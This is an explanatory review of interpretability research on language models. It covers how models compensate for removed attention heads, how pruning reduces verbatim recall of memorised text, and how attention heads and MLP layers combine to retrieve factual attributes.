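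Components can also oppose each other during ordinary processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to partly reverse the previous layer's output. The later layer also adjusts the strength of this reversal based on the earlier layer's output, so weakening one layer should weaken the opposition from the next. But this can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern.

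*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each cause contributes to the recovery on sentences like those about Mary and John. When the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the correct name were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from changes in other heads and MLP layers, and 0.32 from heads that normally lower the score of a retrieved name but now lowered it less. Most of the remainder came from rescaling.

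They then compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters more than compensated, and its logit difference ended 0.05 above its original value. In the model with 12 billion parameters, the logit difference fell by 0.38. Self-repair still helped the larger model, since preventing selected heads from responding made the damage worse.

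He and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the removal of attention layers generally harming larger models less. The two experiments are hard to compare because one removed heads that mattered for a particular task and the other removed layers that seemed to matter least. Still, self-repair alone probably doesn't explain why large models can lose so many attention layers.

### How an average hides a rare use

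A head can also look redundant without any compensation if the model seldom needs it. A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token, and the unit is the nat. Suppose a model needs a certain head on one token in 10,000, and losing the head costs 5 nats there. The mean loss rises by

5 / 10,000 = 0.0005 nats

Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss, so a perplexity of 10 would rise only to 10.005. On the affected token, however, the probability of the right answer would be divided by e⁵, or about 148, so a probability of 0.9 would fall to 0.006. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen tokens would also have a 37% chance of containing no affected token.

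A head that stores facts might rarely be needed. Information about who owns Beats Music helps predict far fewer than one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, so removing a head that stored this fact and a few hundred others would hardly change mean loss. Rushing and Nanda provide some evidence that heads matter on few tokens. They found that heads' large direct effects were concentrated on a small share of tokens, so they reported self-repair for the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most.

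Accuracy scores can hide changes in a similar way. Gupta and colleagues review earlier research on compressed models in which accuracy barely changed even though some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Perplexity also did not reveal failures on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

Rare uses add up when researchers remove many heads. If 729 heads each had a rare use of the size above, on different tokens, removing them all would raise the mean loss by 0.36 nats, and a perplexity of 10.08 would become about 14.5. If perplexity instead stays the same, either most of the heads had no such use on the test text or the pruning improved other predictions enough to offset the losses. In either case, the heads may still have uses that the test text does not contain.

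### Pruning and verbatim recall

An experiment in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) shows how much a benchmark can miss. They removed heads that a model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text, then tested whether it could still reproduce passages from its training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, produced exactly the next 32. They also ran the test with 16 and 50 tokens.

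Like Voita and colleagues, they selected the heads with trainable gates, but each gate was either open or closed and the model's weights stayed fixed. They trained the gates on a separate part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to minimize

max(0, L_gated − L_original) + λ · Σ σ(α)

L_gated and L_original are the losses with and without the gates. The first term penalizes any increase in loss but does not reward a decrease. Each α is a trainable number, and σ(α) converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A gate is open when this value is above 0.5, so the second term pushes gates to close. Of all the gate settings reached during training, the researchers kept the one with the lowest loss relative to the original model on its batch of text.

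The gates removed 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, 396 of the 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B and 374 of the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of heads at random, five times for each model, and averaged the results.

| Model | Heads removed | WikiText perplexity | Passages reproduced (16 tokens) | (32 tokens) | (50 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | none | 10.08 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
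| GPT-2-XL | 729 by gates | 9.16 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 at random | 146.82 | 140 | 330 | 910 |
| Pythia-2.8B | none | 7.56 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 by gates | 7.32 | 4,726 | 2,875 | 4,770 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 at random | 18.30 | 5,365 | 4,326 | 4,661 |
| Pythia-6.9B | none | 6.90 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 by gates | 6.73 | 4,221 | 3,500 | 4,202 |
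| Pythia-6.9B | 374 at random | 17.20 | 4,905 | 4,751 | 4,310 |

Removing heads with the gates improved all three models' perplexity on WikiText, but it also reduced the number of passages they reproduced in the 32-token test, by 91% in GPT-2-XL, 86% in Pythia-2.8B and 83% in Pythia-6.9B. The improvement in perplexity may partly reflect a better fit to Wikipedia's style, because the gates were also trained on text from WikiText.

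The researchers repeated the pruning with gates trained on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. These gates removed fewer heads, and verbatim recall fell less. With 558 heads removed, GPT-2-XL's LAMBADA accuracy went from 61.3% to 61.5%, and the model reproduced 1,133 passages in the 32-token test. The two sets of gates selected different heads, which suggests that verbatim recall depends on heads throughout the model rather than on one small group.

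Removing random heads also reduced recall, but it badly damaged the models' general ability to predict text, so their failure to recite long passages is unsurprising. In the Pythia models, removing the heads selected by the gates reduced recall about as much as removing random heads, or more. Heads that these models didn't need for WikiText were therefore still needed for verbatim recall.

The random control for GPT-2-XL needs checking because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report the same counts, 140, 330 and 910, whether they removed 729 heads or 558. Averages over different random selections are very unlikely to match on all three tests, so one set of figures may have been copied by mistake. The random counts for both Pythia models differ between the two experiments. The main comparison, between intact and gate-pruned models, doesn't depend on the control.

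### Did the removed heads store the text?

The fall in recall fits two explanations. The removed heads may have stored part of the memorised text in their own weights. Or they may have carried the signals that trigger recall, such as which passage the model is reproducing and how far through it the model is, while MLP layers or the remaining heads supplied the words.

The verbatim test is also very strict, because a single wrong token counts as a failure. The pruned GPT-2-XL reproduced all 32 tokens 8.5% of the time, which is the rate expected from a model with an independent 92.6% chance of getting each token right. A model could therefore fail most of these tests while recalling most of the text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that other ways of prompting or sampling might still recover the passages.

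To look for a mechanism, they compared how the models processed memorised and other text. In the intact models, heads more often placed over 95% of their attention on one position when the text was memorised, and different heads more often focused on the same position. The models were also much more confident on memorised text. In Pythia-2.8B, the gap between the two highest token scores averaged 8.79 on memorised text and 2.01 on other text. Pruning reduced these gaps to 3.60 and 1.86. In GPT-2-XL, it reduced the gap on memorised text from 7.68 to 3.86.

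The researchers propose that many heads together normally produce a strong signal towards the memorised continuation, and that pruning weakens that signal. They say this evidence is correlational, so concentrated attention might cause the confidence, or some other change might cause both. Memorised text may also be easier to predict, and they leave a comparison with equally predictable text to future work. Even if their account is right, it doesn't show whether the heads supplied words or signals.

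An experiment could distinguish between the two readings by controlling where the removed heads' outputs go. The experimenter would run the intact model on a memorised passage, save these outputs, and erase from the saved copies anything that directly raises the score of the correct next word. The experimenter would then run the pruned model on the same passage, feeding the edited outputs to its later layers but leaving them out of the final sum that determines the prediction. If the model recited the passage again, this would support the trigger reading, because it would show that the later layers could supply the words once they received the right signal.

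The experimenter would also need to test whether the heads can supply words themselves, this time adding their unedited outputs only to the final sum. If this restored the passage, the heads must have written the words, but they might have copied them from vectors where an MLP layer had already placed them. To rule this out, the experimenter could use the same erasure test as for facts, removing the next word, but not the identity of the passage, from the vectors that the heads read. Heads that still wrote the word would be storing part of the text.

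Much of the technique for this already exists. Gong and colleagues fixed the outputs of chosen heads at saved values, and Gupta and colleagues blocked a head's output from reaching selected later heads while every other component still received it. Erasure would be harder, because directions can overlap. The result would also apply only to recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test factual recall, and a model may retrieve the owner of Beats Music differently from how it retrieves the next word of a memorised page.

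## How does a model recall one attribute of a subject?

Much of the evidence that attention moves attributes comes from Geva and colleagues, who traced how two models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". In their account, the vector at the subject's last token, "Music", first gains many attributes of Beats Music in the early layers, a step they call subject enrichment. Information about the relation then reaches the last position, "by". Finally, in a step they call attribute extraction, attention heads at the last position in the upper layers read the subject's vector and write "Apple". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) describes a similar sequence as the canonical picture of factual recall, but notes that recent work has found several mechanisms that contribute additively.

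Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion. They took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of facts written as incomplete sentences, and kept only those that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They studied only the first token of each answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

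The three steps therefore describe successful recall, and may not apply when a model gives a wrong answer or doesn't know the fact. Some correct answers may also be guesses. One of the prompts is "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is", and a model could guess "Italian" from the name without knowing anything about him.

### Blocking attention to the subject

Information about Beats Music can reach the last position only through attention. Geva and colleagues tested where this happens with a method they call attention knockout, which cuts the connection between two positions in chosen layers. A head computes its attention weights as

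Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + Mᵢₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is a score that the head calculates from the vectors at positions i and j, and M is a mask. The mask is normally 0 for position i and everything before it, and −∞ for later positions. Since exp(−∞) is 0, later positions get no weight, and this is how a decoder-only model keeps a position from reading ahead. To block the last position N from reading position j, the experimenter sets

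Mₙⱼ = −∞ for every head in the layer (with n = N)

The weight Aₙⱼ then becomes 0, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one.

The experimenters blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because if they had blocked only one, the same information could have arrived through the layers next to it. They moved this window through each model and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

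Blocking the subject's positions in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%, which would reduce 0.5 to 0.2. Blocking the other positions lowered it by 35 to 45% at most, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last position depends on the relation first and on the subject later. The subject's information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject came before or after the relation, so word order doesn't explain the timing.

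Part of the damage comes from the method itself, because blocking attention to some tokens rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. Suppose "Beats" and "Music" are one token each, and a head at the last position puts 0.80 of its attention on "Beats", 0.15 on "Music" and 0.05 on the other three positions together. Blocking "Music" alone raises the weight on "Beats" to 0.94. Blocking both subject tokens raises the weight on the other three positions from 0.05 to 1.00, so the head writes twenty times as much of their content as usual.

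Many heads place surplus attention on the first position, which belongs to the subject in "Beats Music is owned by". Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position usually did substantial damage whatever token was there. When they repeated the experiment and left that position open, the largest fall from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. The peaks for the subject and for the other positions were still clear, so the correction affects the size of the effect more than the order of events.

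The subject's last token matters most for the prediction. Geva and colleagues blocked all but one of the subject's positions in GPT-2 XL. The prediction usually stayed intact when the last position was left open, but its probability typically fell by half or more when only an earlier one was. This makes sense because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Beats Music" only the vector at "Music" can represent the whole name.

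Knockout can also miss subject information that reaches the last position indirectly, which Geva and colleagues call leakage. Before the blocked layers begin, the position of "owned" may already have received information from "Music", and the last position can then get it from "owned". A large fall in probability still shows that the blocked connection mattered, but the subject may have been relevant even if the fall is small.

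### How the relation reaches the last position

Information about the relation seems to arrive over several layers. When Geva and colleagues blocked the non-subject positions in only one layer of GPT-2 XL at a time, the answer's probability hardly changed. Some of the measured effect of blocking these positions comes from blocking the first token. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking them reduced the answer's probability by about 20% when the first position was included, but by less than 5% when it wasn't.

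They also tested the Beats Music prompt with a second method that doesn't block anything. They multiplied each position's vector, at each layer, by the gradient of the score for "Apple", which estimates how much that vector contributes to the score. In both models, the vector at "owned" contributed in the first few layers and then faded, apparently because the last position had absorbed its information. The subject's vectors stayed relevant much longer. Across all the prompts, the subject's vectors mattered until about two thirds of the way through the layers.

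Popovič and Färber looked for the relation directly in the outputs of attention heads. They recorded each head's output at the position just before the answer in four newer models from the Llama and Qwen families. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish five relations, using five examples of each. Its accuracy was about 90%, compared with 20% for random guessing. When they gave the classifier only the part of each output that came from the subject's last token, its accuracy was about 65%.

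Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from positions other than the end of the subject. The 65% is still well above chance, probably because the subject limits which relations are possible (companies have owners but no mother tongue). A classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so this result shows that information about the relation has arrived, but not what the later layers do with it.

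### How the subject's vector gains attributes

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues needed a way to count attributes in a vector. They projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and checked how many were related to the subject:

attributes rate = (number of the 50 tokens that are in Aₛ) / 50

Aₛ is a set of tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning subject s, excluding common words and very short tokens. If 24 of the 50 tokens are in the set, the rate is 48%. The sets averaged about 1,100 tokens, out of about 50,000 in the models' vocabulary, so 50 random tokens would score roughly 2%.

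The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and in the middle and upper layers it was much higher at the subject's last token than at the other tested positions. The initial token vectors explain only a little of this. The average of a subject's initial vectors scored 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. The best single token of each subject scored 19.3% and 28.6% on average, respectively.

The rest had to come from attention or MLP layers. Geva and colleagues zeroed either the attention updates or the MLP updates at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLP updates cut the rate by about 88%, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30%. Starting from 48%, these cuts would leave about 6% and at least about 34%, respectively.

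Early MLP layers are necessary for enrichment, but this doesn't prove that they store all the attributes that disappear when their updates are zeroed. An early MLP layer might combine "Beats" and "Music" into a representation of the company, and a later component might add "Apple" in response. Zeroing the early layer's updates would then remove "Apple" too. It can also disrupt other processing.

The smaller figure for attention also needs careful interpretation. Without attention, the vector at "Music" would contain no information about "Beats". It might still promote general words about music, many of which appear in articles about Beats Music. The attributes rate counts related words, so it could stay fairly high even if the model had lost the information about who owns Beats Music.

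More direct evidence comes from what the MLP layers write. An MLP layer's output is a sum over the rows of its second matrix, W₂:

mᵢ = Σₖ cₖ · (row k of W₂)

The numbers cₖ depend on the text, but the rows are fixed after training. For each subject, Geva and colleagues examined the rows that contributed most in the first 20 layers of GPT-2 XL. For Beats Music, one of the main rows in layer 20 promotes "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud". At the subject's position, an MLP layer therefore writes something that favours "Apple".

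This row looks more like a general entry for consumer technology than a record of who owns Beats Music, and it would presumably help with many other subjects. Geva and colleagues also found such examples by reading through the lists, and they leave measuring how common these examples are to future work.

### How the attribute reaches the last position

Geva and colleagues tested for extraction by projecting each layer's update at the last position onto the vocabulary. They count an extraction event when the highest-scoring token in the update is the same as the model's final prediction:

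argmax(E · a) = final prediction

Here, a is the attention layer's update, and E converts it to vocabulary scores. For MLP layers, the update is m. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

In GPT-2 XL, attention layers extracted the attribute for 68.2% of prompts, and MLP layers for 31.3%. On average, about two attention layers per prompt did this. In GPT-J, the rates were 76.7% and 41%. These extractions occurred mostly in the upper layers, where blocking the subject had also hurt predictions the most.

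They then repeated the test while blocking what the last position could read. The table gives the extraction rate of the attention layers.

| Positions blocked from the last position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All subject positions | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Subject's last token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All non-subject positions, including the last position itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
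| The last position itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| All except the last position itself | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| All except the subject's last token | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| All except those two | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Blocking the subject cut the rate by more than half in both models. In GPT-2 XL, leaving both the subject's last token and the last position open gave 44.4%, higher than leaving either one open alone. Geva and colleagues conclude that the important information is concentrated at these two positions. The evidence is weaker in GPT-J, where leaving both open gave 34.8%, less than half the normal rate and only slightly more than the 31.3% for the subject's last token alone. Most of these blocks also covered the first position, so the general damage from blocking it may have lowered some of the figures.

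Extraction also continued for around 30% of prompts even when the subject's positions were blocked. The attribute may have reached the last position through other tokens, or the model may have guessed a likely answer from the relation.

The extraction rate can miss useful updates. An update that ranks "Apple" second doesn't count, although it might help a great deal, and several such updates could together produce the right answer. GPT-2 XL answered more than a fifth of the prompts correctly without an extraction event in any attention or MLP layer. The rate can also overcount, because a head's update can count as an event even when it repeats an attribute that an earlier layer had already written at the last position.

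Extraction depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues replaced the enriched subject vectors entering later attention layers with vectors saved from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same for the non-subject positions had a weaker effect, so their vectors need less processing. The extraction rate was 5% with the initial vectors at these positions, but 59% with the vectors from just after the first layer.

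### Selecting an attribute or creating it

To test whether a head could simply copy the most prominent token in the subject's vector, Geva and colleagues found the rank of the attribute, such as "Apple", in that vector for every extraction event. The average rank was 999.5, compared with 1 in the attention layer's update. They conclude that the attention layer raises the attribute above many other tokens rather than just passing it on unchanged.

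A rank of about 1,000 in a vocabulary of 50,000 puts the attribute in the top 2%. A few very poor ranks can also raise the average a lot. If the attribute ranked 10th for 98% of the events and 50,000th for the other 2%, the average would be about 1,010. Geva and colleagues don't give a median, so the typical rank could be much better than the average of 999.5.

The attribute's low rank is consistent with a head that only selects information already in the subject's vector. That vector has to represent many attributes. Suppose it is the sum of 100 attribute vectors, each of length 1 and all at right angles to each other. The sum has length √100 = 10, so each attribute accounts for only 1% of its squared length. A head that kept only the owner's direction would output only "Apple", so the attribute would rank first even though the head stored no fact about Beats Music.

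*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* shows that a trained network can work in roughly this way. Small transformers learned artificial facts by making each subject's vector approximately a sum of its attributes, and an MLP layer selected the attribute that the relation called for. The researchers then froze the MLP layer and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded a new set of facts. The frozen layer retrieved these facts too, so it had learned a general rule for selecting attributes. The experiments tested an MLP layer in a one-layer model, so they show that such selection is possible, but not that attention heads in GPT-2 XL do it.

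The rank is equally consistent with a head that partly creates the attribute. Suppose the subject's vector gives "music" a score of 6, "streaming" 5 and "Apple" 2. The numbers below compare two heads that both discard "music" and "streaming".

| | Selecting head | Partly creating head |
|---|---|---|
| What it does with the 2 for "Apple" | multiplies it by 4 | passes it on unchanged |
| What it adds on recognising Beats Music | 0 | 6 |
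| Score it writes for "Apple" | 8 | 8 |
| Score if "Apple" is erased from the subject's vector | 0 | 6 |

Both heads turn a weak attribute into the top token, and the attribute's rank before and after is the same for both. Geva and colleagues didn't run the erasure test that would distinguish the two, though their finding about head weights suggests that heads create at least some of the attribute information.

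The rank may also depend more on the projection than on what the vector contains. If the middle layers represent "owned by Apple" in a different direction from the one that raises the score of the token "Apple" at the end of the model, the attribute could be strongly present and still rank poorly.

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximated everything a model does between the subject's vector and the answer with one linear function per relation. For almost half of the relations, this function gave the model's own answer more than 60% of the time. For some others it failed even though the model answered accurately, so the model must use a more complicated, non-linear process for them. Success with a linear function shows that the subject's vector contains enough information to determine the attribute, but not necessarily the attribute itself. A value-output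 matrix is also linear, so the function could include a lookup from "Beats Music" to "Apple".

A more recent experiment raises the same question at a much earlier point in the model. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts it had answered correctly. They copied the subject's vectors from one layer into all later layers, so that those layers could not change them. They then found the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the right answer. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

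Hochman and colleagues take this to mean that the attribute is fully available by then. But the rest of the model was still running normally, so the vectors might have held only enough to identify the subject, and attention heads or MLP layers at other positions might have supplied the attribute. The researchers also tried to recover the subject's full name by inserting its vectors into another prompt. This worked in only 12.9% of the Llama cases and 9.1% of the Qwen cases, which is some evidence against the vectors mainly encoding a name. The vectors could still identify the subject in a form that this test can't detect.

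Their results also complicate the view that the last position reads a single enriched vector near the end of the model. They replaced the subject's vectors in the earlier layers with those of a different subject and kept the original vectors only in the later layers, where they were supposedly sufficient. The model failed on 44.5% of prompts in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. In these cases, other positions must also have needed to read the right subject in the earlier layers.

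Hochman and colleagues found redundancy within enrichment itself. They searched for small sets of layers that were enough to process the subject when the remaining layers received vectors from another subject of the same type. A typical set had about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. For more than 80% of the prompts in each model, they also found a different set that worked, usually larger and deeper in the model. A model can therefore still recall a fact after losing some of the layers that normally help to retrieve it, much as it can after losing an attention head. They caution that a model may not use these alternative sets in an ordinary run.

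### When the prompt states the fact

A model can also answer from a fact in the prompt, and in that case the last position depends much less on the subject. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, gave Llama-2-7B and Phi-2 a question together with a short passage that contained the answer once. Using attention knockout to block the subject in the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5% in both models. Blocking the answer's tokens in the passage lowered it by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2.

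These models may also have known the facts from training, since the researchers drew the questions from a set of well-known facts. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, avoided this problem with invented personal facts. In one example, the prompt says that the user's dog is called Pepper and asks for the dog's name, and the model has to complete "Your dog's name is". Jumle ran the same prompt with "Rocky" in place of "Pepper", then patched vectors from the Pepper run into the Rocky run. The measure was

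share recovered = (D_patched − D_Rocky) / (D_Pepper − D_Rocky)

where D is the score of "Pepper" minus the score of "Rocky". A share of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means that it switched the answer completely.

Patching the word "dog" in the question recovered 0.00 at every layer, in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B. The vector at "dog" evidently didn't pick up the name, even though the question comes after the statement. Patching the position of "Pepper" recovered 1.00 until the late layers. The name stays at the position where the prompt states it, and the model reads it from there.

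Jumle also used attention knockout on Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking five layers at a time. Blocking the last position from attending to "dog" in the question caused no loss in any window. Blocking it from attending to "Pepper" removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt (95% confidence interval 41 to 81%), and only when the window covered the last layers, 23 to 27. Jumle attributes the remaining benefit to other tokens that relay the name, the kind of leakage Geva and colleagues warned about.

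The experiment covered only seven facts and two small models. The word "dog" appears in both the question and the opening words of the answer, so after the mention in the question was blocked, the model could still use the one in the answer to find the right fact. Patching the mention in the answer recovered at most 0.03, so it didn't hold a copy of the name either.

Attention clearly moves the attribute here. No model could have learned an invented dog's name in training, and Jumle could change the name without changing the subject. Changing only the attribute is much harder with Beats Music, because replacing it with YouTube changes both the subject and the owner.

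## Which heads extract the attribute, and how do they share the work?

Geva and colleagues measured extraction for whole attention layers, each of which adds up the outputs of many heads. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied heads individually and found that several kinds of head and the MLP layers each contribute part of the answer. The correct attribute gets the highest score because these contributions overlap on it.

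They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, using 106 hand-written prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", that covered ten relations. They kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and the right answer usually ranked first.

### Splitting a head's output by source

Applied to a single head's output, vocabulary projection gives the amount that the head adds directly to each token's score. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. Since a head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, Chughtai and colleagues split it further. The part of token t's score that comes from position j through one head is

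Aₙⱼ · (xⱼ · Wᵥₒ) · eₜ / S

Here Aₙⱼ is the attention weight from the last position n to position j, eₜ is the unembedding vector for token t, and S is the divisor from the final normalization. Summing over the subject's tokens gives the subject's share of the head's contribution, and summing over the relation's tokens gives the relation's share.

This calculation removes nothing from the model, so it measures only a head's direct effect.

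### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Chughtai and colleagues sorted heads by how much of their support for the correct attribute came from the subject and how much from the relation, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. In a subject head, the subject's share is more than ten times the relation's, and in a relation head the reverse is true. They call the remaining heads mixed.

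The enriched vector at the subject's last token was passed through each head's value-output matrix to see what subject heads write. Head 9 in layer 21 produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer. It produced "fight" for the Colosseum and no clear attribute for Stephen Hawking. The test doesn't show whether the sport was already in the vector or whether the head's matrix supplied it.

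Relation heads promote many possible answers without favouring the right one. On a prompt about which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the strongest relation head promoted countries including England, the Netherlands, France and Germany. As a causal test, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs on prompts about other subjects. On prompts about sports, performance did not fall on average, so these heads were not supplying information about the particular athlete. On prompts about countries, the correct answer's lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

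A mixed head draws on both the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 in layer 22 added 0.397 to "basketball" from the subject's tokens, only slightly more than the 0.354 it added to "football". From the relation's tokens, it added 1.026 to "basketball" and 1.082 to "games". Neither part clearly separates "basketball" from the alternatives, but "basketball" has the highest total, 1.427, followed by "games" with 1.354.

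The MLP layers at the last position behave more like relation heads. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, their combined output most favoured "Niger" and the first token of "Burkina Faso". They raised the scores of many countries, and the correct one often ranked quite low among them. This finding applies only to the last position, so it doesn't conflict with the role of early MLP layers in subject enrichment.

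Among the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These percentages leave out several components that lowered the score.

The boundary at a ratio of ten is somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge. The position a head reads from also doesn't prove what kind of information it reads. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked those tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. An earlier head had evidently moved information about the player to the relation's tokens, where the relation head read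 it.

### How the parts add up

Subject heads often promote attributes unrelated to the relation in the prompt, which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject heads still raise the score of "basketball". Head 17 in layer 22, for example, attends strongly to the names of basketball players whatever the relation is.

The model can still give the right country because the other contributions don't favour "basketball". The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

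| Part of the model | "USA" | "France" | "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head for sports | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Subject head for countries | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mixed head | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MLP layers at the last position | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The largest single contribution is to "basketball", and the MLP layers favour "France", but "USA" has the highest total. If these were the only three tokens, the model would give "USA" a probability of 84% and "basketball" 5%. Misfiring therefore does little harm as long as the correct answer has a much higher total than the others.

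Chughtai and colleagues describe recall as additive when several components independently raise the correct answer's score, differ in which other tokens they raise, and together produce a stronger answer than any of them alone. They speculate that combining several simple processes is easier for models than learning one long process that gets everything right.

Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases where a head's attention to the subject changed with the relation in an interpretable way, all involving countries. More often, subject heads wrote the same attributes whatever the relation, and other components made the requested kind of attribute score highest. This changes the account Geva and colleagues suggested, in which relation information at the last position helps attention select the right attribute.

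### Why a contributing head can look redundant

In the illustrative table, "USA" still ranks first when any one row is removed. Removing the subject head for countries takes away a quarter of the score for "USA", which still leads by 4.5 to 4.0. Its probability falls from 84% to 53%, but this drop would not show up in a test that counts only correct answers. The other contributions don't change, so "USA" stays first without any self-repair.

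Removing rows together has a different effect. Without the subject head for countries and the mixed head, "France" scores highest, at 3.5, and without the relation heads and the MLP layers, "basketball" does, at 3.2.

Chughtai and colleagues tested how much each kind of component contributes by ablating only its direct path to the final scores. Later components still received the original signals, so self-repair could not mask the effect. The table gives the increase in loss on the correct answer for four of the eight relations they report.

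| Relation | Loss before | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

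Every removal increased the loss, but by very different amounts. Removing the relation heads raised the loss on country prompts from 0.51 to about 4.1, although these heads hardly distinguish one landmark from another. Part of recalling a fact is establishing what kind of answer the prompt requires. The experiment measured loss rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the top answer changed.

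Two heads could also divide the work so that neither is redundant. In a hypothetical example from Chughtai and colleagues, one head adds 1 to "Apple", 2 to "Google" and −2 to "Microsoft", and another adds 1, −2 and 2 to the same three names. Together they add 2 to "Apple" and nothing to the others. Neither head ranks "Apple" first on its own, so removing either one would give the wrong answer. The researchers had hoped to find this arrangement in factual recall, but the evidence did not support it as the main explanation.

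The study used a small set of prompts, mostly about common attributes such as sports and countries. All three kinds of head also appeared in briefer tests on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

### Circuits for kinds of knowledge

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, used ablation to find which connections a model needs for a given kind of knowledge. They treated GPT-2 medium as a graph of heads and MLP layers, with an edge wherever one component's output can reach another. They visited the edges in order, set the signal along each one to zero, and calculated

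S(e) = log p(answer with edge e) − log p(answer without edge e)

If S was below a threshold, they deleted the edge for good. They call the remaining graph a knowledge circuit.

This procedure can make one of two equivalent heads look essential. In a model with both the copying head and the lookup head, the procedure could delete the connection from whichever head it reached first, because the other would still supply the answer. The remaining head's connection would then be necessary. A head in the circuit therefore didn't necessarily matter more than a head outside it.

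The circuits contained less than 10% of the original graph. On the facts used to build them, the full model had the right answer among its top ten tokens 98% of the time and the circuits had it there 73% of the time, averaged over 14 kinds of knowledge. On other facts of the same kinds, the averages were 44% for the full model and 47% for the circuits. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

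The averages cover large differences between relations. On the new facts, the circuit for official languages scored 75%, compared with 16% for the full model, while the circuit for the colour inside a fruit scored 13%, compared with 93% for the full model. Yao and colleagues suggest that components outside the circuit may add noise. But the language circuit could also put the right answer in the top ten more often by promoting common languages for every country, much as relation heads do, without recalling the individual facts any better.

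Yao and colleagues then projected the outputs of individual heads onto the vocabulary and again found subject, relation and mixed heads. They call the subject heads "mover heads". *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) defines a mover head as one that transfers information and extracts attributes from the enriched subject, so the name does not specify whether the head only moves the attribute or helps to create it.

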